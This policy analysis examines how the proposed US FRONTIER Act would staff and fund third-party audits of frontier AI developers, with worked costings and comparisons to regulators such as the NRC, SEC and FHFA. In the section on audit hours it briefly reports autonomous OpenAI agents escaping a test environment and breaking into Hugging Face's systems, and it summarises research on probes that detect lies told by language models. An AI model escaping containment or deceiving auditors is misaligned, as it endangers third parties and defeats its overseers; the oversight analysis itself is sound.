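Critics have objected that the FRONTIER Act barely creates the office that would carry it out, and they are largely right. One line in the definitions provides for an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. No section sets up an office, provides for its staff, makes it easier to hire technical experts or authorizes any money. The bill also does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing body.

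The Under Secretary's duties take up much more of the text. Within 180 days of enactment, the new official must issue three sets of regulations, after public notice and comment, and open two confidential channels for reports from developers. The official must then license and supervise IVOs, review incident reports, run the register and review the thresholds.

The office could exist despite this criticism. The Constitution allows Congress to let the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers, so one line may be enough to create the post. Congress could fund the office even without an authorized sum, and the Secretary could lend the Under Secretary some of CAISI's staff. But the office would open with no money or employees of its own, and a continuing resolution would not supply any.

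The bill gives the office only one small source of income, the fees that large developers must pay to cover the cost of registering them. These fees do not cover licensing IVOs, writing regulations or reading audit reports. The Under Secretary might also have to wait for an appropriation before spending them, because federal agencies normally have to pay what they collect into the Treasury unless a statute lets them keep it, and the bill does not clearly do so.

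An underfunded office would delay the more demanding IVO assessments but leave the shallower compliance audits in place, even though developers pay for both. Compliance audits could begin before the Commerce Department acts, because developers can hire an unlicensed auditor. However, the frameworks under audit might be weak if the department had not yet issued its minimum requirements. IVO assessments could not begin until someone wrote the rules and issued a licence.

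The bill's predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered both the audits and the money. This discussion draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, had one section on CAISI and another on IVO audits and assessments. Its 269 pages also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which would at least have given the center a figure to cite when asking for an appropriation.

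Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft, partly because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The split may make each bill easier to pass, but Congress could now enact the audit duty without authorizing any money for the office that supervises it. Obernolte said in September that the bills could be recombined for a single vote.

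### How the other texts compare

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature had passed a frontier model safety bill shortly before the federal draft appeared. That bill, SB 315, would require an audit every year from 2028, the closest state counterpart to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal more with the private organizations that would do the auditing than with requiring yearly audits of every developer. Both would raise money through registration fees, but the state could spend it only "upon appropriation", so the legislature would still decide each year how much to release.

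New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and incident reports but no yearly outside audit. The office that oversees it is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which normally recovers its costs by charging the companies it regulates. If the department also charges AI developers, the office will depend less on general tax revenue than the Under Secretary would. Steadier funding wouldn't guarantee audits, though, because the Act doesn't require them.

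The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate AI models but does not require it to. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, which can go deeper than a compliance audit because they examine the model itself. But the Act does not set how many evaluations the AI Office must do or how often, so it could lawfully evaluate no models in a year. The power is suited to investigating a particular concern, but it cannot assure the public that someone has examined every developer.

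Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint in August 2026 that would involve the government more directly. It calls for government examinations and for audits by auditors the government assigns, so a developer could no longer seek out a lenient auditor. But government examinations would need public staff, so coverage would depend more on the regulator's budget than it does under the FRONTIER Act.

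| Text | Audit duty | Who performs it | Public money | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yearly compliance audit of each large developer; IVO reports on each very large one at least every six months | Auditors and licensed IVOs that developers hire | No sum authorized; fees cover registration only | House bill, in committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Would add audits of recursive self-improvement | Full text not released | Full text not released | Summary only |
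| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Outside audits and assessments of frontier developers | IVOs | $100 million a year authorized for CAISI, fiscal 2027–29 | Discussion draft, since divided |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | Outside auditors | No funding clause known | State law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for private auditing bodies | Private organizations | Registration fees, available only "upon appropriation" | State bills |
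| New York RAISE Act | No yearly outside audit | No auditor; a state office supervises | Department normally charges the companies it regulates | State law, in effect from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Power to evaluate models, with no set number | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | EU budget | In force |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, August 2026 | Government examinations and assigned audits | Officials, and auditors the government assigns | None, since a blueprint cannot provide money | Proposal |

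No known AI law or bill sets a percentage of developers for the government to audit. The FRONTIER Act does not, because its duties apply to every large or very large developer. The closest existing promises are yearly audits of each covered company, and under the FRONTIER Act private firms would carry them out.

### What a federal duty would do to state audits

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois and New York laws and California's SB 53, a transparency law, as examples of laws the clause targets. Illinois would probably lose its power to enforce the audits it has promised from 2028.

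The clause would bar states from requiring similar assessments even if the Commerce Department never licensed an IVO. Underfunding one federal office could thus leave the largest developers without an independent assessment of their frameworks anywhere in the country. A drafter could avoid this by letting state audit laws stand until the federal system is running.

Some public critics of the clause confuse it with its predecessor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June discussion draft. The clause in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so Fiefia's objection applies to it even more strongly.

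Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On 19 November 2026 she released a new summary that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under floor preemption, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

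That question could be especially difficult for audit laws. One state might cover fewer companies than the federal bill but require a finished report every year, which is stricter than the federal duty to retain an auditor. Another might require less frequent audits but have them done by officials with more access. Unless the revised bill explains how to compare frequency, depth and coverage, developers and states are likely to ask the courts to decide.

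### The federal bills after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress before the elections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from September, lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. At a conference that month, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill might be eligible for a floor vote in December. At the time, Saxena reports, Representative Sam Liccardo of California said third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

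Democrats then won control of both chambers and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides its new treatment of state laws, her version would widen the duty to report incidents and require disclosures and audits concerning recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI models with little human involvement.

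The addition would change what some auditors have to examine, because checking the use of AI in research means looking at work inside the company, often before there is a finished model to test. The July text already has IVOs consider risks from internal use, but only at very large developers. How much the new duty adds will depend on whether it also applies to smaller developers and how the bill defines recursive self-improvement.

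Bills that Congress has not enacted when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan's party will then control the committees, which makes her version the more likely starting point. It will still need some Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes to end debate under current Senate rules, and the party's 259 House members are 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto if everyone votes. Republicans may be more willing to support audits that companies pay for than a new federal office with its own budget.

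## Estimating the staff and money the promised audits need

A law that sets who must be audited and how often also implies a budget, even if no one has calculated it. The annual workload is the number of audits due that year multiplied by the hours each one takes. Dividing that workload by the hours one auditor can spend on audits in a year gives the number of auditors needed. The total cost is their pay and overheads plus computing, secure facilities and travel.

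Auditors spend far fewer hours on audits than their agency pays for. A year of 52 forty-hour weeks has 2,080 paid hours. Holidays, leave and illness might take 300 of them, and training, meetings and administration several hundred more. It is therefore more realistic to plan on 1,200 productive hours per auditor, since an estimate based on all 2,080 would greatly understate the number of auditors needed.

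### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A law covers ten frontier developers and requires an agency to audit half of them, or five, each year. Each audit takes 4,800 hours, or eight people working full-time for fifteen weeks. Five audits take 24,000 hours, so at 1,200 productive hours per person a year, the agency needs 20 auditors. At $300,000 each, including benefits and overheads, they cost $6 million a year. Computing for tests adds $1 million per audit, bringing the total to $11 million a year, or $2.2 million per audit.

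Suppose Congress provides 25 percent less, or $8.25 million. That would pay for 3.75 audits, but a partial audit does not satisfy the duty, so the agency would complete three. Coverage would be 30 percent instead of 50, and the number of finished audits would fall by 40 percent.

The result is worse if the agency has already hired all 20 auditors when it learns of the cut. Their pay still takes $6 million, which leaves $2.25 million for computing, enough for only two audits. Coverage falls to 20 percent, and some auditors lack the computing to run their tests. This could easily happen when Congress settles the budget late.

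### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time. Every row except the last assumes that the agency can adjust its staff to the new figures.

| Change to the example | Auditors needed | Cost of five audits | Complete audits for $11 million | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | $11.0 million | 5 | 50% |
| 2,400 hours per audit | 10 | $8.0 million | 6 | 60% |
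| 9,600 hours per audit | 40 | $17.0 million | 3 | 30% |
| 1,000 productive hours per person | 24 | $12.2 million | 4 | 40% |
| $350,000 per person | 20 | $12.0 million | 4 | 40% |
| $2 million of computing per audit | 20 | $16.0 million | 3 | 30% |
| Five of the 20 posts vacant | 20 | $11.0 million | 3 | 30% |

Hours per audit matter most to the cost estimate. Doubling them adds $6 million, while doubling the computing adds $5 million. Doubling the cost of each auditor would also add $6 million, but government pay scales are public, so an estimate of pay is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two. An estimate of hours could easily be that far off, because hardly anyone has carried out a full audit of a frontier developer.

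Vacancies reduce coverage even when the budget is not cut. With 15 auditors the agency has 18,000 hours, enough for 3.75 audits, so it completes three. It also spends $1.5 million less than planned on pay, and a legislator who looks only at the accounts might conclude it had too much money. Five audits need all the hours that 20 auditors supply, so even one vacancy leaves the agency 1,200 hours short and unable to finish the fifth. Funding 23 posts would cost another $900,000 a year and let the agency finish all five audits with three posts empty.

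### How many hours an audit takes

Outsiders have worked inside a frontier developer on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the report of the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

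Three people working eight hours a day for six days work 144 hours, or 3 percent of the 4,800 in the example. Longer days and time spent writing afterwards would raise the total, but it would probably still be a small fraction of 4,800. At roughly 20 hours a question, 4,800 hours would cover more than 200 questions. An audit of a whole safety framework could well involve that many, but the rate is a weak guide because questions about one incident draw on the same logs, while questions about model security, testing and internal decisions each require new material and different experts.

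An investigation as small as the one at OpenAI would use less than 1 percent of the year's hours and barely affect the schedule in the example. One as thorough as a full audit would use a fifth of the hours, leaving the agency time for only four of its five planned audits.

Nuclear plants receive much heavier oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each American plant. If each had 1,200 productive hours a year, the two would supply 2,400 hours, half the example's 4,800, before any visits by specialists. By that standard, 4,800 hours is not excessive for a company whose failures could be catastrophic. But nuclear inspectors have decades of procedures to follow, and the plants they inspect change slowly. AI auditors would have to work out many of their methods during the first audits, which will probably take longer than later ones.

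The hours also depend on how much confidence an audit has to provide. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the organization. If two of the example's five audits were at the second level and took twice as long, the agency would need 28 auditors and $13.4 million.

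Annual audits also leave gaps, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want periodic audits combined with automated monitoring and reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Setting aside another 10 percent of the example's hours for this extra work would require two more auditors, at $600,000 a year. That may be too little for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

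### How far data and computing can replace access

The amount of testing an auditor needs depends partly on what the developer lets the auditor see. Developers often resist showing auditors a model's internal workings, to protect their trade secrets and their users' privacy. Goyal and colleagues measured whether more data or computing could make up for limited access, and found that it depends on what the auditor is looking for.

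The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied the probes' data, compute and access to the model. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available, and compute meant the size of the probe. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind that output. Further levels added the model's internal layers, the successive stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of data, compute and access 64 times and compared the results.

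In one task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes between the groups. For reasonably large probes, more access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a bigger set of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The small effect of access is not surprising, because the gap between the groups is a property of the model's outputs, which even an auditor with the least access can see.

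Access was essential for catching a developer who cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however much data and computing they used. Access to the score behind the prediction helped, as did access to two of the three internal layers. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

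The task closest to frontier auditing was to detect lies told by four large language models. The researchers scored each probe by how reliably it ranked lies as more suspicious than honest replies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers averaged 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 averaged by probes with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

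These averages cover four models whose results differed. For Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. A legal rule about access calibrated on one model might therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score was 0.99 on the kinds they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, they were close to chance on two of the models. More data often made the scores on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted too closely to the lies in their training data. An agency could therefore spend a lot on data and get better only at detecting kinds of deception it already understood.

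None of this converts directly into dollars. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the largest language model in the study had 72 billion. The study measured compute only by the probe's size, leaving out the expense of running the model under audit, and it did not vary the auditors' working hours. Two of the three tasks used very small models, and the third used ready-made transcripts. The study's maps of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which probably makes the probes look better than they are, although other methods might do better with the same resources.

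Still, the results on lies and cheating are a good reason for drafters to settle access before the budget. A clause that gives auditors access to one internal layer of a model costs the public almost nothing. If an agency had to double its testing because it lacked that access, the cost in the example would rise from $11 million to $16 million, and for some tasks the extra testing would not help.

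### Checking the example's prices

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a cost model for CAISI in May 2026. The model starts with a salary of $195,200, near the top of the normal federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10 percent for overheads, and a further 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. It also includes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

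These rates give $10.4 million for 20 auditors and three support staff. That is close to the example's $11 million, but staff cost more, and computing for all five audits costs about $700,000 instead of $5 million. The lower computing figure is probably more accurate for audits that consist mainly of reading records and interviewing staff. Audits with extensive tests of the developer's best model could easily need the higher one.

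More tests also take more staff time. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to tell whether it really solved a problem, or whether it failed because the question was faulty. They may also have to try several set-ups before a model shows its full abilities. An agency that bought more computing without hiring more people would soon have more results than its staff had time to check.

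The example leaves out secure facilities, which could cost more than everything it includes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities. The center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lower set-up figure, spread over ten years, comes to $15.5 million a year. The center would do much more than audit companies, so an audit programme might need only a small part of its facilities.

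Auditors could avoid most of this expense by working on the developer's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The company would then control the rooms, the equipment and much of the timetable. That may be acceptable for reading documents, but it's a poor arrangement for tests whose details the auditor wants to keep from the company.

Tests that involve classified information, for instance about biological or nuclear weapons, need specially approved computers, and the government has few that are suitable for advanced AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* reports that US Central Command acquired 28 advanced AI chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nothing comparable on the Defense Department's classified networks. At the time, companies were building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands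 of the same chips.

Travel matters much less. An allowance of $50,000 per audit would add about 2 percent to the example's cost.

### What CAISI has to spend

CAISI would be an obvious choice to run government audits, but its entire yearly appropriation is smaller than the example's budget. The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 appropriation for its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. CAISI therefore had no guaranteed minimum.

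Reports often give CAISI's budget as $15 million. That figure includes $5 million that is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology projects. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, but not 2027. In November 2026, a month into fiscal 2027, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year.

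The President had asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. According to IFP, this consisted of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill in May by 32 to 28. A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the Science Committee could not put more in the bill because the appropriators had set a ceiling.

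The example's five audits would take 110 percent of a $10 million budget, 55 percent of $20 million and 41 percent of $27 million. CAISI already has many other tasks, from testing foreign models to representing the United States in international standards bodies. IFP estimates that a basic version of this work needs $26 million a year and a full version $84 million, and neither estimate covers a duty to audit companies. If IFP is right, even a $27 million budget would leave $1 million for audits after paying for the basic version, less than half the cost of one audit.

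The $100 million a year often cited in debates about CAISI does not come from a costing of audits. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte believed the true need was close to that sum, but withdrew an amendment for it because nobody could yet know the exact amount. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million and cites the America First Policy Institute in support, but the institute recommended $50 million to $100 million.

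NIST could probably find the money for five audits in its own budget. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats shows $725 million in the House bill for NIST's research and measurement programmes, excluding local projects. The $11 million in the example would be about 1.5 percent of that. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over most of the account that pays for these programmes. But any money they moved to audits would come from another NIST laboratory, and they would not have to move it again the next year.

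### Staff at CAISI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in early 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute, so an audit duty on the example's scale would occupy most or all of them. Its technical staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. If CAISI assigned such people to audits, it would have few left to test models.

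In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realized he used to work for Anthropic, a frontier developer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and NIST's director took over as acting head. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would take at least a tenth of the center's staff.

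Transformer reports that in June the administration had also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. This keeps the findings from the public and deprives anyone planning an audit programme of useful evidence, because a record of completed assessments would show how much work a team this size can do in a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI, with more than three times as many staff. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. Transformer's comparison, based on $15 million for CAISI, implies a little under $90 million. The America First Policy Institute's figure of over $330 million is a total commitment, not an annual budget.

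The UK institute's extra resources seem to help it find more vulnerabilities. Transformer found several credited to the institute in OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, since CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish. The UK institute tests models and has no power to regulate companies, so its budget indicates the cost of a strong testing program. Company-wide audits would be an additional expense.

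The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. When the Commission launched the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The office also has many duties besides evaluating frontier models, so its total headcount overstates its capacity for audits. A better measure would be the number of people who can test a model or examine a company's safety practices, multiplied by the hours each has left after other work.

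### Why a bigger budget does not immediately produce auditors

More money helps only if the agency can hire, and federal pay is low compared with what AI companies offer. The normal federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. The America First Policy Institute compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Federal agencies can add bonuses, but total pay generally cannot exceed $250,600 without special approval. The FDA has had trouble filling inspector posts even though it does not have to compete with employers that pay this much.

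If the agency matched the companies by paying auditors $500,000, and overheads rose in proportion, each auditor would cost about $900,000. The example's 20 auditors would then cost $18 million, and the whole programme $23 million. A government agency probably wouldn't have to match industry pay in full, because some people will accept less to do public service or to get unusual access to frontier models. It should still budget for the top of the federal scale, so IFP's $350,000 per person is a safer estimate than the example's $300,000.

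Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies may skip many of the usual steps when they recruit for technical AI jobs until 2028, which speeds up selection but does not attract more candidates. Auditors who need classified information must also get a security clearance, which can take months, and until then they draw a salary without being able to do the whole job. Sexton points out that private companies will have more trouble than a government agency getting access to classified information.

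Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the supply of potential auditors. People who join the government from AI companies may have to sell most of their shares in technology firms. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit work. These rules are worth having, because an auditor who owns shares in a developer or hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient. But they exclude or discourage many of the people who know frontier developers best. Burns's removal may discourage more, because it suggested that past work at the wrong company could end a government career within days.

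One response is to hire people for short periods. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI needed to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The government's Tech Force programme, which plans cohorts of 1,000 technologists serving one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is encouraging, though people who express interest may not apply or be qualified to audit.

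A simple count of staff overstates how much work auditors on short tours can do. If a new auditor serves for two years but needs six months to become fully useful, the agency loses up to a quarter of that person's working time. If it lost the full quarter, it would need about 27 auditors to do the work of 20, at an extra cost of $2.1 million a year. Longer appointments would reduce this loss but would probably attract fewer people from industry.

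The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. The proposal is for the Defense Department, but an audit agency might want to copy it. It could suit specialists in cybersecurity or biology whose employers do not develop frontier models. A frontier developer's employee should not audit that developer, and its competitors would have good reason to refuse the employee access to their secrets.

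Because of these delays, a new agency is likely to miss its target in the first year even if Congress provides all the money. If the agency in the example hired its 20 auditors at a steady pace over the year, it would have ten on average. They would supply 12,000 hours, enough for two complete audits and half of a third. Coverage would be 20 percent, or lower if the recruits needed training. A law could allow for this by requiring two audits in the first year and five a year starting in the second or third.

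Private firms can pay auditors more than federal limits allow, but they would recruit from the same small pool. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audits would cover every large developer rather than half of them. If there were ten such developers and each audit took 4,800 hours, the firms would need 40 people in total, twice as many as the agency in the example. The government would also need officials to check the firms' work. At 300 hours per report, checking ten reports would take 3,000 hours a year, which would require three officials and cost $900,000. The bill does not authorize this money, though it is a small sum compared with the cost of the audits.

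## Choosing who pays for the audits

The five audits in the worked example would cost $11 million a year. That is small compared with what frontier developers spend, so lawmakers could reasonably charge the companies instead of taxpayers. Regulators in other industries have tried several ways of charging companies, with mixed results.

### Fees that still need an appropriation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills the nuclear plants it regulates for its inspectors' time, at just over $300 an hour in fiscal 2025, and charges a yearly fee of about $5 million per reactor. These charges must recover nearly all of the commission's budget, but it can spend only what Congress appropriates. California's two AI bills would treat their registration fees similarly. At the NRC's hourly rate, the example's 4,800-hour audit would cost a developer about $1.5 million.

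Nuclear plants get a great deal of inspection for this money. The NRC oversaw 95 reactors in 2025, and its baseline programme, the minimum for every plant, takes thousands of hours per reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The commission has usually reported completing the programme each year, under a definition of completion it wrote itself. Under the NRC inspection manual, a year counts as complete if each region misses no more than four procedures and no plant misses more than one. With four regions, the commission could miss 16 procedures and still report completion.

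That tolerance is small and public, but reductions in depth are harder to notice. Recent NRC revisions allow inspectors to complete a procedure with the minimum number of samples instead of a larger nominal number. They also lengthen the cycle for cybersecurity inspections from two years to three and cut one engineering inspection team from seven people to six. A shortage of money may not be the reason, since an executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

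The NRC charges nuclear plants fees but needs an appropriation from Congress to spend them, so it temporarily stopped baseline security inspections when Congress failed to pass a budget in 2025. It carried out 162 security inspections that year, down from 180 in 2024, though the lapse may not account for the whole drop.

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that someone has to restrain a regulator when the companies it charges cannot refuse to pay. Nuclear operators complained for years about rising fees, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee per reactor. Without similar restraint, an AI audit office might also expand and charge developers for the added expense.

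The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges a small fee on stock sales and adjusts the rate so that receipts match its appropriation. Cutting the SEC's budget therefore saves taxpayers almost nothing, but Congress still sets it every year. The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) counts 15,400 investment advisers that it supervises. In fiscal 2023 it examined 2,362 of them, about 15 percent, and expected to examine 14 percent in each of the next two years, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*. At 15 percent a year, the average adviser would wait almost seven years between examinations.

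Coverage of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients, was 49 percent in the same year. The SEC examined only 344 of the roughly 3,400 firms, but the 49 percent includes examinations by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that charges its member firms and needs no appropriation. FINRA also has far fewer firms to examine than the SEC has advisers, so its funding can explain only part of the difference in coverage.

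No law sets how often the SEC must examine an adviser. Where a law does set a frequency, the agency has done much better on the same yearly appropriation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires it to review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, and the agency's inspector general found that it had met this requirement (SEC OIG, 2026). The SEC must also examine each of the roughly ten registered credit rating agencies every year, and it has regularly reported doing so. Reviewing a filing is desk work and costs much less than examining a firm, but the rating agencies are a close parallel to frontier AI developers. A clear duty to examine about ten companies seems achievable on a yearly budget.

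The SEC's latest difficulty is a loss of staff. About 12 percent of its employees left through voluntary departure programmes in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the inspector general's figure of 17.8 percent for total attrition, which is more than five times the previous year's. By contrast, the administration's plan for fiscal 2027 would cut the examination budget by $3 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of the $468.5 million that Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) gives for the examinations division.

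Boujoukos and colleagues, who are lawyers for investment firms, expect the SEC to respond with more examinations by correspondence, in which examiners do not visit the firm. The SEC counts these the same as general on-site examinations in its statistics. Coverage could therefore stay steady while the examinations become less thorough.

### Assessments outside the yearly budget

Federal law requires an on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for a sound bank with less than $3 billion in assets. The regulators pay for these examinations from charges on banks, deposit insurance premiums and, at the Federal Reserve, mainly investment income. A government shutdown does not stop their examiners. Apart from a small number of late examinations, they have kept to the schedule, which is a better record than the FDA's or the nursing home inspectors'.

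The source of the money only partly explains that record. In the early 1980s the bank regulators already had their own income, but they cut their examination staff and examined banks less often, shortly before a wave of bank failures. They could have afforded more frequent examinations, but did not make them a priority until Congress imposed the 12-month rule in 1991.

Regulators can also have money and still lack examiners. After Signature Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that since 2020, about 40 percent of its posts for supervising large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. It had finished some planned reviews late and had not finished others. In January 2025, after the President froze federal hiring, the FDIC reportedly withdrew about 200 job offers, mainly to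 new examiners. An AI audit office that charges developers would still need an explicit exemption from such a freeze.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies, which makes it the closest existing model for a body that supervises private AI auditors. It must inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. The board has largely kept up with the yearly inspections, which cover about 14 American firms. At each of the largest firms, it examines several dozen audits, a small fraction of the total.

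Most of the PCAOB's income comes from a fee on public companies, so the accounting firms it inspects do not pay for it directly. The SEC approves its budget, and Congress does not vote on it. Yet for years the board could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, because the Chinese authorities refused access. It gained full access in 2022, after Congress threatened to bar companies with uninspected auditors from American stock exchanges. More money would not have secured that access, and an AI audit office could face the same problem with a foreign developer.

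Housing finance offers the most direct comparison of assessments with and without a yearly vote. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The companies paid for OFHEO, but it needed an appropriation to spend the money, so they could lobby the appropriators over their regulator's budget. OFHEO had to examine both companies every year but failed to prevent the large accounting scandals that came to light in 2003 and 2004. Its director repeatedly asked Congress to free it from the yearly appropriations process.

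In 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which can spend its assessments without an appropriation. FHFA took control of both companies about five weeks later, too soon to test whether steadier funding could have prevented their collapse. Its later record is discouraging. FHFA's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency had completed less than half of the targeted examinations it planned at Fannie Mae for 2012 to 2015, and just over half of those at Freddie Mac. Targeted examinations look closely at a particular risk. FHFA still examined both companies every year, so its nominal coverage was 100 percent, but it did far less of the detailed work than it had planned.

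FHFA's record is the best evidence against relying on assessments alone. The agency had secure income, a legal duty and very few companies to examine, but it still fell behind on the in-depth work in its examinations. An AI audit law would need a minimum standard for each audit as well as a reliable source of money.

### Whether an independent budget stays independent

Congress can fund an agency without voting on its budget every year. Critics say this evades Congress's power of the purse, and a lower court ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on those grounds because the bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). It held that an appropriation needs only to be a law that identifies a source of public money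 and authorizes spending it for designated purposes.

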